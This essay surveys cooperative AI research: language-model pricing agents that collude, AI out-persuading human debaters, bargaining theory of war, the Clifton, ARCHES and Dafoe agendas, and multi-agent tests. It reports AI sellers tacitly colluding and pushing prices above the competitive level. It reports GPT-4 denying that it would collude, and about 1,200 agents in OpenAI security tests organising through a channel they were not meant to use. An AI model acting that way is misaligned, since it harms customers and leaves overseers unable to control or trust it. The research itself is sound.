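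Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, for 300 periods per run. In one set, they repeated that profit mattered most; in the other, they pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, and profits came close to a monopolist's with the first. To find out why, they reset some runs and replaced the model's notes with sentences about avoiding price wars from other runs. The model then set substantially higher prices, so trying to avoid price wars was at least part of the cause.

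The result partly holds for newer models. In February 2026, two copies of GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average, when the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. They earned about 43% of the extra profit available from collusion. Models can also collude by dividing markets between them, as they did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), where they chose how much of several goods to produce.

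It is less clear that these models are running cartels, which depend on punishing members who cheat. To test for punishment, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's next moves with its moves in the original. A firm that maximizes only its current profit would match 29% to 44% of a rival's price cut anyway, so only a stronger response counts as punishment.

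Of nine language-model sellers that had received no special training, only GPT-5.2 passed this test, by matching the cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like outcomes. The other sellers that charged high prices mostly followed rules that ignored their rivals. Some seemed to anchor on the currency, because their prices changed relative to the competitive level when the researchers multiplied all amounts by ten. Many wrote about price wars but never started one. High prices hurt customers in either case, but a seller that misreads its market needs a different remedy from one that punishes competitors.

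Collusion between language models also breaks down fairly easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied which agents competed with each other.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted model | 10% |
| Two models, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
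| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

When the models differed in size, the larger one tended to lead on price and the smaller one to follow, so customers were no better off. Three sellers raised prices even more than two did, but took longer.

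The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Models that saw the full price history and set a new price every period kept prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when models received summaries and set a range of prices with probabilities only once every 25 periods. When models with different set-ups competed, one sometimes kept its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it slightly, and both prices stayed above cost. An inspector who checked only the model and its instructions would miss these differences.

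A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad's group, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing algorithms raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted them. This is a problem for the optimistic hypothesis, because spreading the technology to all the sellers seems to have harmed customers. "Broadly distributed" therefore has to mean that the people affected by an agreement also gain cooperative skill, and can use it in time.

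### Does coercive skill cancel out?

The chess analogy works when two sides improve equally and improvement is free. Suppose two campaign groups share a budget of 12 in proportion to their skill at persuading officials. They are equally skilled, so each gets 6. Either can double its skill at a cost of 1. If only one does, it gets 8 and keeps 7 after paying, while the other gets 4. Each group is better off doubling its skill whatever the other does, so both do, and each ends up with 5 instead of 6 because their gains in skill cancel out. If only one group can afford to improve, its gain is not cancelled out, and the other group is left with 4 instead of 6.

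Persuasion, like coercion, can serve good or bad ends, though it need not involve threats and so is not coercion in the agenda's sense. Measuring persuasive ability gives some idea of how evenly matched two sides are likely to be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message and rated it again.

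The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching sessions in which the debaters could practise against the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

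The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

The same skill also increased donations to charity. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Few would object to this use, but the skill could also serve bad causes. Critch similarly worried that theoretical research on how agents make decisions could help advertisers control public opinion to an unreasonable degree.

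Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that access to persuasive AI will be equal. Large companies, political campaigns and governments may get the best systems first. Even if both sides of a contest have them, the suppliers could tilt the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

The AI's effect on opinion faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the team contacted again five to ten months later. After about four and a half months, it had no detectable effect on a new donation decision. This fading limits how far one conversation can change what a population believes, but it offers less protection when the persuader needs only a single decision, such as a vote or a bank transfer.

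Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence to address destructive skills. They argue that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them became much more cautious towards each other. They may be right, but the record is too short to be strong evidence. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year, the world would still have a 47% chance of avoiding one for 75 years. A single failure of this kind of deterrence may also do more harm than the deterrence had prevented. Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker and the attacker has something to lose. A fraudster who runs thousands of anonymous agents may meet neither condition.

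### Larger groups and the people outside them

Dafoe and colleagues infer from biological and human history that better cooperation will probably favour groups that are larger, more inclusive and beneficial to more people. Simple cells combined into complex ones, complex cells into multicellular organisms, and some organisms into colonies and societies. Humans went from tribes to cities and then to ever larger states.

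These examples include only groups that survived. A fair test would also count the alliances, empires and trading systems that grew large and collapsed, and compare how long large and small groups last in similar conditions. Survival is also a poor measure of welfare. Most workers in an ant colony never reproduce, and a conquering state may treat its new subjects badly for generations.

Dafoe and colleagues raise the most serious difficulty themselves when they write that competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions. If so, groups often became more cooperative because it helped them defeat or absorb outsiders, and the history that supports the hypothesis also illustrates the danger of exclusion. That mechanism also wouldn't help with problems such as climate change and pandemics, which require cooperation among all of humanity, a group with no rival. Still, as groups grow,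 they take in some former outsiders. A trader from the next city who was once a foreigner without rights may be protected by the same courts when both cities belong to a larger state.

Machines could be the next group to win by cooperating well. Critch warns that research on cooperation between AI systems may help fleets of machines cooperate or collude in ways that leave people out. People would gradually lose their say, and machines that cooperate better and faster might eventually replace them altogether. If the groups that cooperate best tend to win, as the historical argument implies, this outcome becomes more likely as machines get better at cooperating with each other. The agenda's optimism would be justified only if people remained part of the winning group.

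Cooperation between AI agents could exclude people from trade even if no agent is designed to harm anyone. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent can close a deal with another agent in a second, while a human supplier needs a day. The firm has a reason to prefer suppliers that use agents, and those suppliers have the same reason to prefer trading partners that use them. Each choice is sensible and benefits both parties to the deal. After enough of these choices, a person without an agent has nobody to trade with, and the agents' owners may no longer be able to keep track of what their systems agree to.

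So far, machines are not reliably better at cooperating than people. The first teams of agents on the Fermat project lost track of their work, and agents from different companies misread each other's announcements in simple games. But about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's security tests organised themselves through a channel they were not supposed to have, so machines can already cooperate in ways their developers did not intend. In the pricing studies, the profits still went to the firms that used the software, so people were excluding other people with the help of machines. Critch is concerned about a later stage, when no person controls where the gains go.

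### Choosing safer skills

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers prioritize skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is skill at cheap talk, because an agent can ignore a channel that does it more harm than good. This protects only agents that can tell when a channel is harmful, and the people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments mostly could not. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

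The option to ignore a channel also doesn't protect people who are not on it. Two colluding sellers have good reason to keep listening to each other, and their customers don't hear what they say. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which models colluded using ways to communicate other than prices. Even without such a channel, a seller can hardly ignore its rival's prices.

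The agenda's second candidate is multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract. Each party must consent, which gives the parties some protection from each other but doesn't protect outsiders, such as the customers of companies that agree to fix prices. Legal systems usually enforce contracts in general but forbid particular kinds, which requires someone to judge how a contract affects people who did not sign it.

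Similar limits apply to the agenda's other suggestions, which include trusted mediators, reputation systems, hardware that can verify what a device has observed, and norms against lying. All of them favour honesty over deception and would make many threats and frauds harder. But cartels and criminal markets also need their members to deal honestly with each other, so these tools are better at preventing deception than exclusion.

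Another proposal is to separate the skills during training, and some early evidence suggests that the choice of training partners affects what a model learns. Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices against different rivals. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned a fixed mark-up close to the competitive level. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its price high but never to punish. Against a rival that cheated by undercutting, it learned to match the cuts, a tit-for-tat strategy.

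When paired with a copy of itself, each of the last two models could earn the same cartel profits. Only the model that had trained against a cheater punished price cuts, and only in four of nine training runs. So developers may be able to influence whether an agent learns to punish, but leaving punishment out did not prevent high prices. Leaving it out would also remove a threat that honest cooperation often needs. The farmers with the shared well, for example, keep their pumping moderate only because each can retaliate.

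Dafoe and colleagues also ask for environments that test how coercive an agent is. Tran and Yu's copied markets are a good example of such a test for one narrow kind of behaviour, because they show how an agent would respond to a defection that has not happened. Asking the agent is no substitute for this kind of test. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

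It may be easier to control where agents use a skill than whether they have it. In Keppo and colleagues' markets, sellers colluded less when one of them was impatient, when one knew less about its rival's prices, or when there were four or five of them. These conditions also make useful cooperation harder, as they would for the farmers. But a regulator can impose some of them on sellers alone, for instance by restricting the exchange of price data between competitors or by blocking mergers. Firms can also remain responsible for what their agents do. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" at a 2026 conference, in a remark quoted by Fish and colleagues.

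Such rules need somebody to represent the outsiders. Competition authorities do this for customers, but they struggle to act against tacit collusion because the law mainly targets explicit agreements. For persuasion, one possible rule is to limit the length and speed of the AI's responses, which removed its advantage over the debaters in the experiments. This limit would weaken appeals for charity as much as fraud, so its value depends on which is more common. It is not yet clear who would notice if people were losing out from deals between machines that nobody monitors any longer.

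## Earlier work on conflict between AI systems

Critch's worry that machines might cooperate so well that they leave people out was already old by 2020. For more than ten years, people interested in AI risk had debated on mailing lists and internet forums how easily AI systems would cooperate with each other. Others worried that machines would cooperate badly, and that powerful ones might go to war or carry out terrible threats. Two research agendas from the first half of 2020 addressed these fears, one mostly about conflict and the other about human extinction.

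### Merging instead of trading

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AI systems with companies. Companies that want to work together can trade or merge. Trade involves bargaining, enforcing contracts, and missing some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds others, because managers and staff have interests of their own. Dai suggested that merging might suit AI systems much better than it suits companies, since two AI systems could create something like a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

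The example of the two farmers with a shared well shows the appeal of using a single agent. If one agent ran both pumps to maximise the farmers' total payoff, it would pump moderately on both farms, and the total would be 6 instead of 4. It would need no contract, because there would be no second agent to break one.

In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) argued that machines that can merge don't need laws among themselves, which undermines the economist Robin Hanson's hope that machines would keep human laws to settle their own disputes and so would also respect people's property. Dai also argued that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, so a safe AI might lose out to rivals that combine more easily.

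One commenter objected that evolution often favours those who benefit from cooperation without contributing to it. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some way to ensure it was mutual. Another commenter divided every conflict into bargaining over which deal to choose and enforcing that deal, and thought enforcement was the easier part for machines. Merging helps with enforcement, but the agents still have to bargain over how much weight each one's goals will get.

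*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) raises the more basic objection that today's AI systems have no explicit list of goals to combine. It compares AIs that read each other's source code to people who try to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. This seems right for current neural networks, but AIs might still coordinate easily through messages or contracts, or if future machines are easier for people to inspect.

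### When a deal beats a war

In one of these debates, somebody suggested that war happens only when the two sides don't both know who would win, since otherwise they would reach an agreement to avoid the damage of fighting. Someone replied that this assumes they can enforce the agreement. Political scientists had already worked out both points in detail in the bargaining theory of war. James Fearon's 1995 article on why rational states fight is a central source for both Dafoe and colleagues and Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

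Suppose countries A and B are in dispute over something worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.1 whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3. So every split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. This range is 0.2 wide, which equals their combined losses from fighting.

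If such a range always exists, it is puzzling that rational states ever fight. Fearon gave three possible reasons: private information, promises that nobody can trust, and stakes that the parties cannot divide.

To see the effect of private information, suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal probability, and only A knows which. The average is still 0.6. A strong A can get 0.8 by fighting, so it refuses anything less. A weak A will claim to be strong, so B can be sure of peace only if it gives A 0.8 in either case. That leaves B with 0.2, less than the 0.3 it would get on average by fighting, so no settlement is acceptable to both B and a strong A. If B offers 0.2 instead, a weak A accepts and a strong A goes to war.

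A settlement becomes possible in this example if fighting costs each side at least 0.15. Clifton describes a general result by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay. In their model, both sides have private information about their strength, and a peaceful settlement exists only if war is costly enough. This suggests that machines could make peace harder to keep just by making war less costly.

A coming shift in power can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6 today but only 0.2 next year, because B is growing stronger. Next year, war will be worth 0.7 to B, so A will be able to keep at most 0.3, while war today is worth 0.5 to A. A therefore attacks now unless it can gain enough in the meantime to make up the difference. B would be willing to promise A a permanent share of 0.6, since this would leave B with 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it expects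 from war today. But A knows that B would have a reason to break the promise next year. A sudden jump in one country's AI capabilities could create this problem.

Indivisible stakes are a weaker explanation for conflict. If A and B both want a holy city and neither will share it, they can hold a lottery that gives A a 60% chance. Each then has the same chance of getting the city as in a war, without losing 0.1 by fighting. Clifton takes this argument from the political scientist Robert Powell and imagines a trusted war simulator that draws the winner. But the lottery works only if the loser keeps the promise to accept the result, so the commitment problem remains. Dafoe and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, and they too reduce the causes of failed cooperation between rational agents to problems of information and commitment.

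### Threats and suffering on a vast scale

Clifton wrote his agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. The group calls such dangers s-risks, and first defined them as events that would cause vastly more suffering than Earth has ever seen. A reader objected that a civilisation spread over many near-copies of Earth, each with about as much suffering as Earth has today, would seem to meet this definition simply because of its size. The group then changed the definition to require that the suffering be significant relative to expected future suffering.

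The center was most concerned about s-risks caused by conflict, and especially by threats, though malice or accident could also cause them. A blackmailer has reason to threaten whatever the victim cares about most. If an AI or its owner cares deeply about the welfare of others, the most effective threat may be to make them suffer. The center cited the Cold War as a past example of dangerous strategic threats.

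Clifton's broader stated aim is to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among actors with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. These failures include wars, coercion and long-lasting social dilemmas. He expects machines to differ from people in how well they can make binding commitments, change themselves or create successors, and model other agents. Such failures could also happen between people using powerful but narrow AI tools.

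Clifton gives three reasons why threats may work even on rational targets. A rational target that will meet the threatener only once should be able to ignore a threat, because carrying it out after a refusal would only leave the threatener worse off. But a threatener that expects more encounters can build a reputation for keeping its word. Machines may also learn to behave like people, who often turn down unfair offers at their own expense. Finally, a threatener may be able to commit in advance to carrying out the threat.

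In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote about the danger of commitment races, in which an AI may rush to commit itself to a threat before its rival does. Drivers in a game of Chicken have the same incentive, since each wants to lock their steering wheel first. An AI that commits sooner has less time to learn what its rival is doing.

In Clifton's version of Chicken, each driver loses 10 in a crash, while a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. If both have locked their wheels, they crash every time. Greater openness could help, because a country that watches its rival closely can spot a doomsday device while the rival is still building it. It could also hurt, because a driver has more reason to lock the wheel if the other driver can see it.

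Clifton suggests that agents make more careful commitments. An agent would demand a particular split instead of the whole prize, and commit to carrying out its threat only if the other agent refuses that split. Such a split could give each side more than it could expect from playing Chicken, but both agents have to choose the same one, which is difficult.

Suppose two agents can carry out plan X, which gives the first agent a gain of 6 and the second a gain of 2, or plan Y, which gives each a gain of 3. Without an agreement, both get 0. The Nash bargaining solution, a well-known rule, picks the plan with the highest product of gains, which is X (12 versus 9). An egalitarian rule picks the plan with the higher smallest gain, which is Y. Both rules are reasonable, but if the first agent has committed to one and the second to the other, they both get nothing. Clifton acknowledges that his proposal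 is brittle for this reason, and suggests committing to a longer procedure with offers and counter-offers.

### Giving a blackmailer something harmless to threaten

One of Clifton's proposals is the surrogate goal, an idea from Tobias Baumann. An agent commits to acting as if it cared about something that doesn't matter, so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten that instead. For example, an AI that runs a hospital might act as if deleting a worthless file were as bad as harming patients.

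In Clifton's example, if a threat succeeds, the threatener gains 5 and the target loses 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Adding a surrogate goal that is slightly easier to attack changes only the second case. The threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 if it attacks the surrogate, so it has a reason to choose the surrogate, and the target loses nothing it really values.

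A target that gives in still loses 5, so surrogate goals don't prevent successful blackmail. They also have to be convincing. The target must be as likely to give in over the worthless file as over the patients, or the threatener will go back to threatening the patients. The target may also have an incentive to protect the first surrogate with a second, then a third, giving up more resources each time. Surrogate goals would help most in the cases the center fears most, when somebody carries out a threat. But they require an AI whose goals others can verify, which nobody yet knows how to build.

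Clifton also worries that research like his own could backfire, because a better understanding of commitment might make threats more effective. He cites the argument that formal models of rationality did harm in some Cold War planning. He also notes that a single dominant AI power would have no rival of its own size to fight, but that research on international relations gives no simple answer about which distribution of power is safest.

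### Extinction as the thing to avoid

The other agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published by Critch and Krueger in June 2020, focuses on preventing human extinction. They chose extinction partly because it is more concrete than other global catastrophes and partly because nearly everyone agrees that it would be bad. They think that if extinction comes within a century, people will almost certainly have caused it. Natural causes have not wiped out humanity in the last 100 centuries, and a simple rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened puts the chance of natural extinction in the next century at 1/102, or about 1%.

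Critch and Krueger's main concept is prepotence. An AI technology is prepotent if its use would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it. They stress that it would not need to match human intelligence in every respect. They discuss how such a technology might come into use, for instance because developers fail to coordinate or do not recognise what they have built. They also consider social conditions that would raise the risk, such as races between developers and overdependence on machines.

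Critch and Krueger then go through 29 research directions, sorted by how many people or organisations are delegating tasks and how many AI systems are doing the work. The simplest case is one of each, and the hardest is several of each. Only the last four directions concern the hardest case, which is where wars and threats between machines would belong. ARCHES is therefore mostly about how people can understand, instruct and control AI, though it treats the case of one person and one machine as only a beginning. The report discusses possible bad side effects of each direction. It does not rank the directions, whereas Critch later scored ten areas of research.

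### How the agendas compare

| | Clifton | Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation | help people and machines find joint gains |
| **Worst case** | destructive wars and threats carried out by powerful AI | no single one; examples include pandemics, nuclear war and climate change |
| **Main readers** | people in AI safety and strategy, then academics | AI researchers, then other scientists who study cooperation |
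| **Threats** | a central problem, with proposals for deflecting them | one of several downsides of cooperative skill |
| **Methods** | mostly game theory, decision theory and international relations | mostly machine learning, with help from the social sciences |

The difference in aim affects what counts as progress. For Dafoe and colleagues, an AI that helps strangers trade is a success even if it would be useless in a crisis. For Clifton, a technique that prevents one terrible threat may be worth more than many small gains from trade. Their methods differ less than they seem to. Clifton's section on machine learning describes agents that agree on a measure of joint welfare, learn to maximise it and punish any agent that departs from the plan. He warns that permanent punishment would be extremely dangerous, and prefers more forgiving forms.

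The two agendas also draw on much of the same literature, including work by Fearon and Powell and the idea of program equilibrium. Clifton cites experiments by Leibo's and Hughes's teams and Dafoe's earlier research agenda on AI governance. Dafoe and colleagues do not cite Clifton, Kokotajlo or Baumann. They cite ARCHES in a footnote, describing it as an agenda from the AI safety community that partly emphasises cooperation, and they thank Critch for his comments.

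The later agenda need not have borrowed from the earlier ones. Its first draft, by Dafoe and colleagues, dates from August 2019, four months before Clifton's group began posting his agenda on a forum and ten months before ARCHES. Shared sources are enough to explain most of what the agendas have in common. In 2021, Clifton and Dafoe were among the co-authors of a paper on agents that disagree about which outcome is fair, the same difficulty that makes careful commitments brittle.

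### When would work on AI conflict matter?

Some researchers doubted that conflict between AI systems needed dedicated work. Rohin Shah, who edited the Alignment Newsletter, thought the center's agenda made sense for people who consider vast suffering far worse than extinction. For others, he expected more benefit from work on AI that doesn't care about people, since he considered such AI a likelier danger and one that technical research could address more directly.

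In 2022, Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni proposed two conditions that must hold for technical work on conflict between artificial general intelligences to make a difference. These are AI systems with broad abilities at or above the human level. First, such systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict. Second, alignment must be either not enough to prevent the conflict or not needed to reduce it.

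The first condition may be unlikely to hold if very advanced AI systems are extremely good at cooperating with each other, which Dafoe calls the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". A machine clever enough to fight a ruinous war might also be clever enough to find and secure a better deal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni answer that intelligence may not be enough. Proving one's strength or binding oneself to a promise may be too hard to compute, or too risky early in a race, when a rival could exploit the openness. Agents may also make incompatible commitments, as in a commitment race.

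Conflict may also occur because the agents want it. Suppose that, in the example where A has a 0.6 chance of winning, A and B each care about the other's loss half as much as about their own gain. A now refuses any share below about 0.57, and B refuses to let A have more than about 0.63, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 0.2 to less than 0.07. If each cares about the other's loss more than about its own gain, the range disappears. Better information or firmer promises would not restore it, so preventing this kind of conflict requires changing what the agents want.

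The second condition is about whether alignment research would solve the problem anyway. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni count only conflict that results from decisions none of the machines' principals would endorse on reflection. The two farmers' conflict might not meet this demanding standard. Both regret the low water in their well, but each might still endorse pumping heavily, given what the other was doing. The case for separate research is clearer when an aligned AI makes a choice that nobody can undo. For instance, it might adopt a way of bargaining that cannot resolve disputes, or gradually distort its owner's preferences. A disaster could also leave people unable to correct an AI that has misunderstood them.

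If alignment fails, work on conflict could still help by making a misaligned AI less spiteful. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest that developers might do this with fairly crude changes to the training data, made before the AI learns to hide its aims. People might still lose control, but the result could be less bad than a future in which a spiteful AI fights or threatens others. This argument is most persuasive to people who believe that some futures would be worse than extinction.

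The three authors tentatively concluded that the most promising research was on how aligned AI systems should bargain and where a preference for conflict comes from. They expected most real disagreement to be about how likely the various disasters are and how much anyone can do about them, questions their conditions cannot settle. Christiano's expectation that aligned AI would help people negotiate is one reason to think there is little need for this research. The possibility of an early and irreversible mistake is probably the best reason to think otherwise, since help would be of little use afterwards.

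Evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the first condition. In the CoopEval games, language models cooperated far more when they could sign contracts that software enforced. They therefore had much of the skill needed to use a commitment device but could not supply one themselves, which is roughly the gap that the bargaining theory of war gives reason to worry about. The 1,200 agents that organised themselves in OpenAI's security tests did so by sending messages, without merging their goals. All of them belonged to one company, so their success is more relevant to the old fear of machines that cooperate too well than to how the agents of rival companies or countries would behave in a crisis.

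## How the agenda was received and used

The agenda found its first audience at the workshop of December 2020. The speakers included the political scientist James Fearon, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and William Isaac, a DeepMind researcher who asked whether cooperation could make AI fairer. Veterans of multi-agent research, who had the best reason to say that the field already existed, also took part. Sarit Kraus helped organise the day and gave a talk. Jeffrey Rosenschein, who had co-written *Deals Among Rational Agents* in the 1980s, and Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, also sat on a panel.

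### An article and a foundation

On 4 May 2021, *Nature* published a short commentary called *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*. Four of its six authors, Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, had also written the agenda. The other two, Hadfield and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had helped organise the workshop.

The article made a broader complaint than the 2020 agenda, in which Dafoe and colleagues objected that machine learning spent too much effort on games of pure conflict. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the article argued against building autonomous systems, which usually work in environments without other agents, and for building systems that promote mutually beneficial joint action. The article also divided the subject by who cooperates (AI with AI, AI with people, or people with AI's help) rather than by capability, but the older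 scheme remained in use. Larson was still teaching the four capabilities in January 2025, in slides for a course at the University of Waterloo.

In the article, the six authors also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). This has since proved partly wrong. Developers built language models mainly for other purposes, yet the models seem to have gained a good deal of understanding as a by-product, and the best ones play Hanabi fairly well and can design useful contracts. But reliable cooperation between parties with different interests has not emerged in the same way. Without contracts or any similar arrangement, the models in Tewolde and colleagues' games rarely cooperated.

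The article announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with an initial commitment of $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit founded in 2019 to improve the quality of life of future generations. The funder said it supported the foundation's mission of improving the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for everyone's benefit. The EA Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, lists game theory, decision theory, and peace and conflict studies among the funder's interests. These are closer to Clifton's concerns than to most work at DeepMind. The Centre for the Governance of AI credits the agenda with leading to the foundation's creation. But three of the five people first named as prospective trustees, Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz, had co-written the article that announced the foundation. The funding is therefore good evidence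 that the idea appealed to a donor, but weaker evidence that it had persuaded other researchers.

### Shah's doubts about the method

Shah reviewed the article in his newsletter. He worked at DeepMind, though he wrote in a personal capacity, and he had given one of the workshop's short talks. He saw three ways in which the research might reduce existential risk:

- AI systems that cooperate well with any kind of agent should be less likely to fall into conflicts, failed bargains and commitment races.
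- AI systems that cooperate well with people in particular should be easier to align with their principals, and should get on better with everyone else.
- AI systems that help others cooperate could reduce dangers such as engineered diseases, nuclear war and climate change.

Shah thought all three would probably make the world better, and was most enthusiastic about helping others cooperate, where he saw the most room for improvement. He considered the other two almost special cases of it, because an AI that negotiates well for its principal is helping that principal cooperate. This seems to understate the difference between negotiating and mediating a little. A negotiator works for one side and may gain at the other's expense, whereas a mediator such as the Habermas Machine has to produce something both sides will accept.

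Shah was less sure about the method. The article recommended multi-agent reinforcement learning for cooperation between AI systems, which he found "plausible but not obvious". He suggested that it might be better to fine-tune a large language model to be cooperative, using human judgments.

He was right that the agents would be built on language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that interest had shifted to such agents from ones that learn cooperation from scratch. It is less clear that he was right about the training. Companies did fine-tune their models on human judgments, but mostly on judgments of how well the model had served one user. That is vertical coordination, between a model and its user, and the models' poor record without contracts suggests that it does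 not carry over by itself to horizontal problems.

Judging cooperation directly would be harder than judging helpfulness. Rewarding generosity may make the model easy to exploit, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes was in Tewolde and colleagues' games, but if judges reward hard bargaining, two copies of the model may fail to reach a deal. The Habermas Machine is probably the closest thing to a success for Shah's proposal, since it relies on human rankings and also does what he was most enthusiastic about.

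Researchers also continued to train agents against each other. In Tran and Yu's pricing experiments, a small language model learned to punish price cuts only if it had trained against a rival that cheated. So this kind of training can be combined with training on human ratings, and what a model learns from its partners may be hard to teach with ratings alone.

### Places to practise

Dafoe and colleagues had asked for training environments in which cooperative skill is necessary for success, hard but learnable, and measurable. If an agent can do well alone, its score doesn't measure cooperation. If joint success requires a long series of moves that an untrained agent would not make by chance, the agent never receives a reward to learn from. Measurability may be the hardest requirement to meet, because an agent's results depend on its partners. At the farmers' shared well, an agent earns most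 by pumping heavily beside a neighbour that pumps moderately, so a high score can be a sign of exploitation.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) offered a set of tests that fits much of this request. Leibo and Graepel worked on both papers. But Melting Pot came out only seven months after the agenda and mentions it in passing, so it may have been more a parallel project than a response.

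Each test begins with a small simulated world. In one called Clean Up, players earn rewards by harvesting berries, but the berries grow badly when a nearby river gets too dirty. Somebody has to clean the river, but each player would rather harvest. Researchers can train their agents in this world for as long as they like, then test them there alongside background players the agents have never met. Leibo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to produce the background players, which took much less work than designing a new game for every test. They made more than 80 tests, with 2 to 16 players and usually about eight.

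Some tests put the trained agents in the majority and check whether they still cooperate when a few unfamiliar agents are present. Others put them in the minority, where they have to adopt the unfamiliar agents' conventions. A third kind fills every place with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

The rules are designed to penalise a fixed division of labour. Suppose training in Clean Up produces two agents that clean and six that only harvest. These eight may do very well together. But the test draws each player independently, so if all eight places went to agents from this group, there would be no cleaner about one time in ten (0.75⁸). If all eight players were copies of one agent drawn at random from the group, there would be no cleaner three times in four.

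Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward were often less robust with unfamiliar partners than agents trained to maximise their own reward. One plausible reason is that agents trained alongside partners who share their aim never learn to deal with selfish ones, much as the Overcooked agents trained only with copies of themselves could not adapt to people. If so, agents need more than a cooperative goal to learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

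The main score counts only what the trained agents earn, so exploiting the background players raises it. Leibo and colleagues suggest also checking how the background players fare and how equally they share any benefit or harm. The tests leave out communication through language, which Leibo and colleagues described as the largest area of existing research that the tests didn't cover. Within a few years, language had become the main way AI agents interacted with each other.

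### The Concordia contest

Smith and colleagues, who included Leibo, moved the Melting Pot design into language. Their contest, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, used Concordia, a program in which agents describe in words what they want to do and a "game master" decides what happens. The contest had five settings:

- friends choosing which pub to meet in, when a pub may unexpectedly be closed
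- merchants haggling over prices
- workers deciding whether to join a strike
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders
- contestants on a reality show who talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt

The contest attracted 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. All had to use the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that no team could win by paying for a better one. The teams wrote the code around the model, for instance to give it a memory or do its arithmetic. They practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones. Some of the partners in the new scenarios were uncooperative, so an agent that always cooperated could lose.

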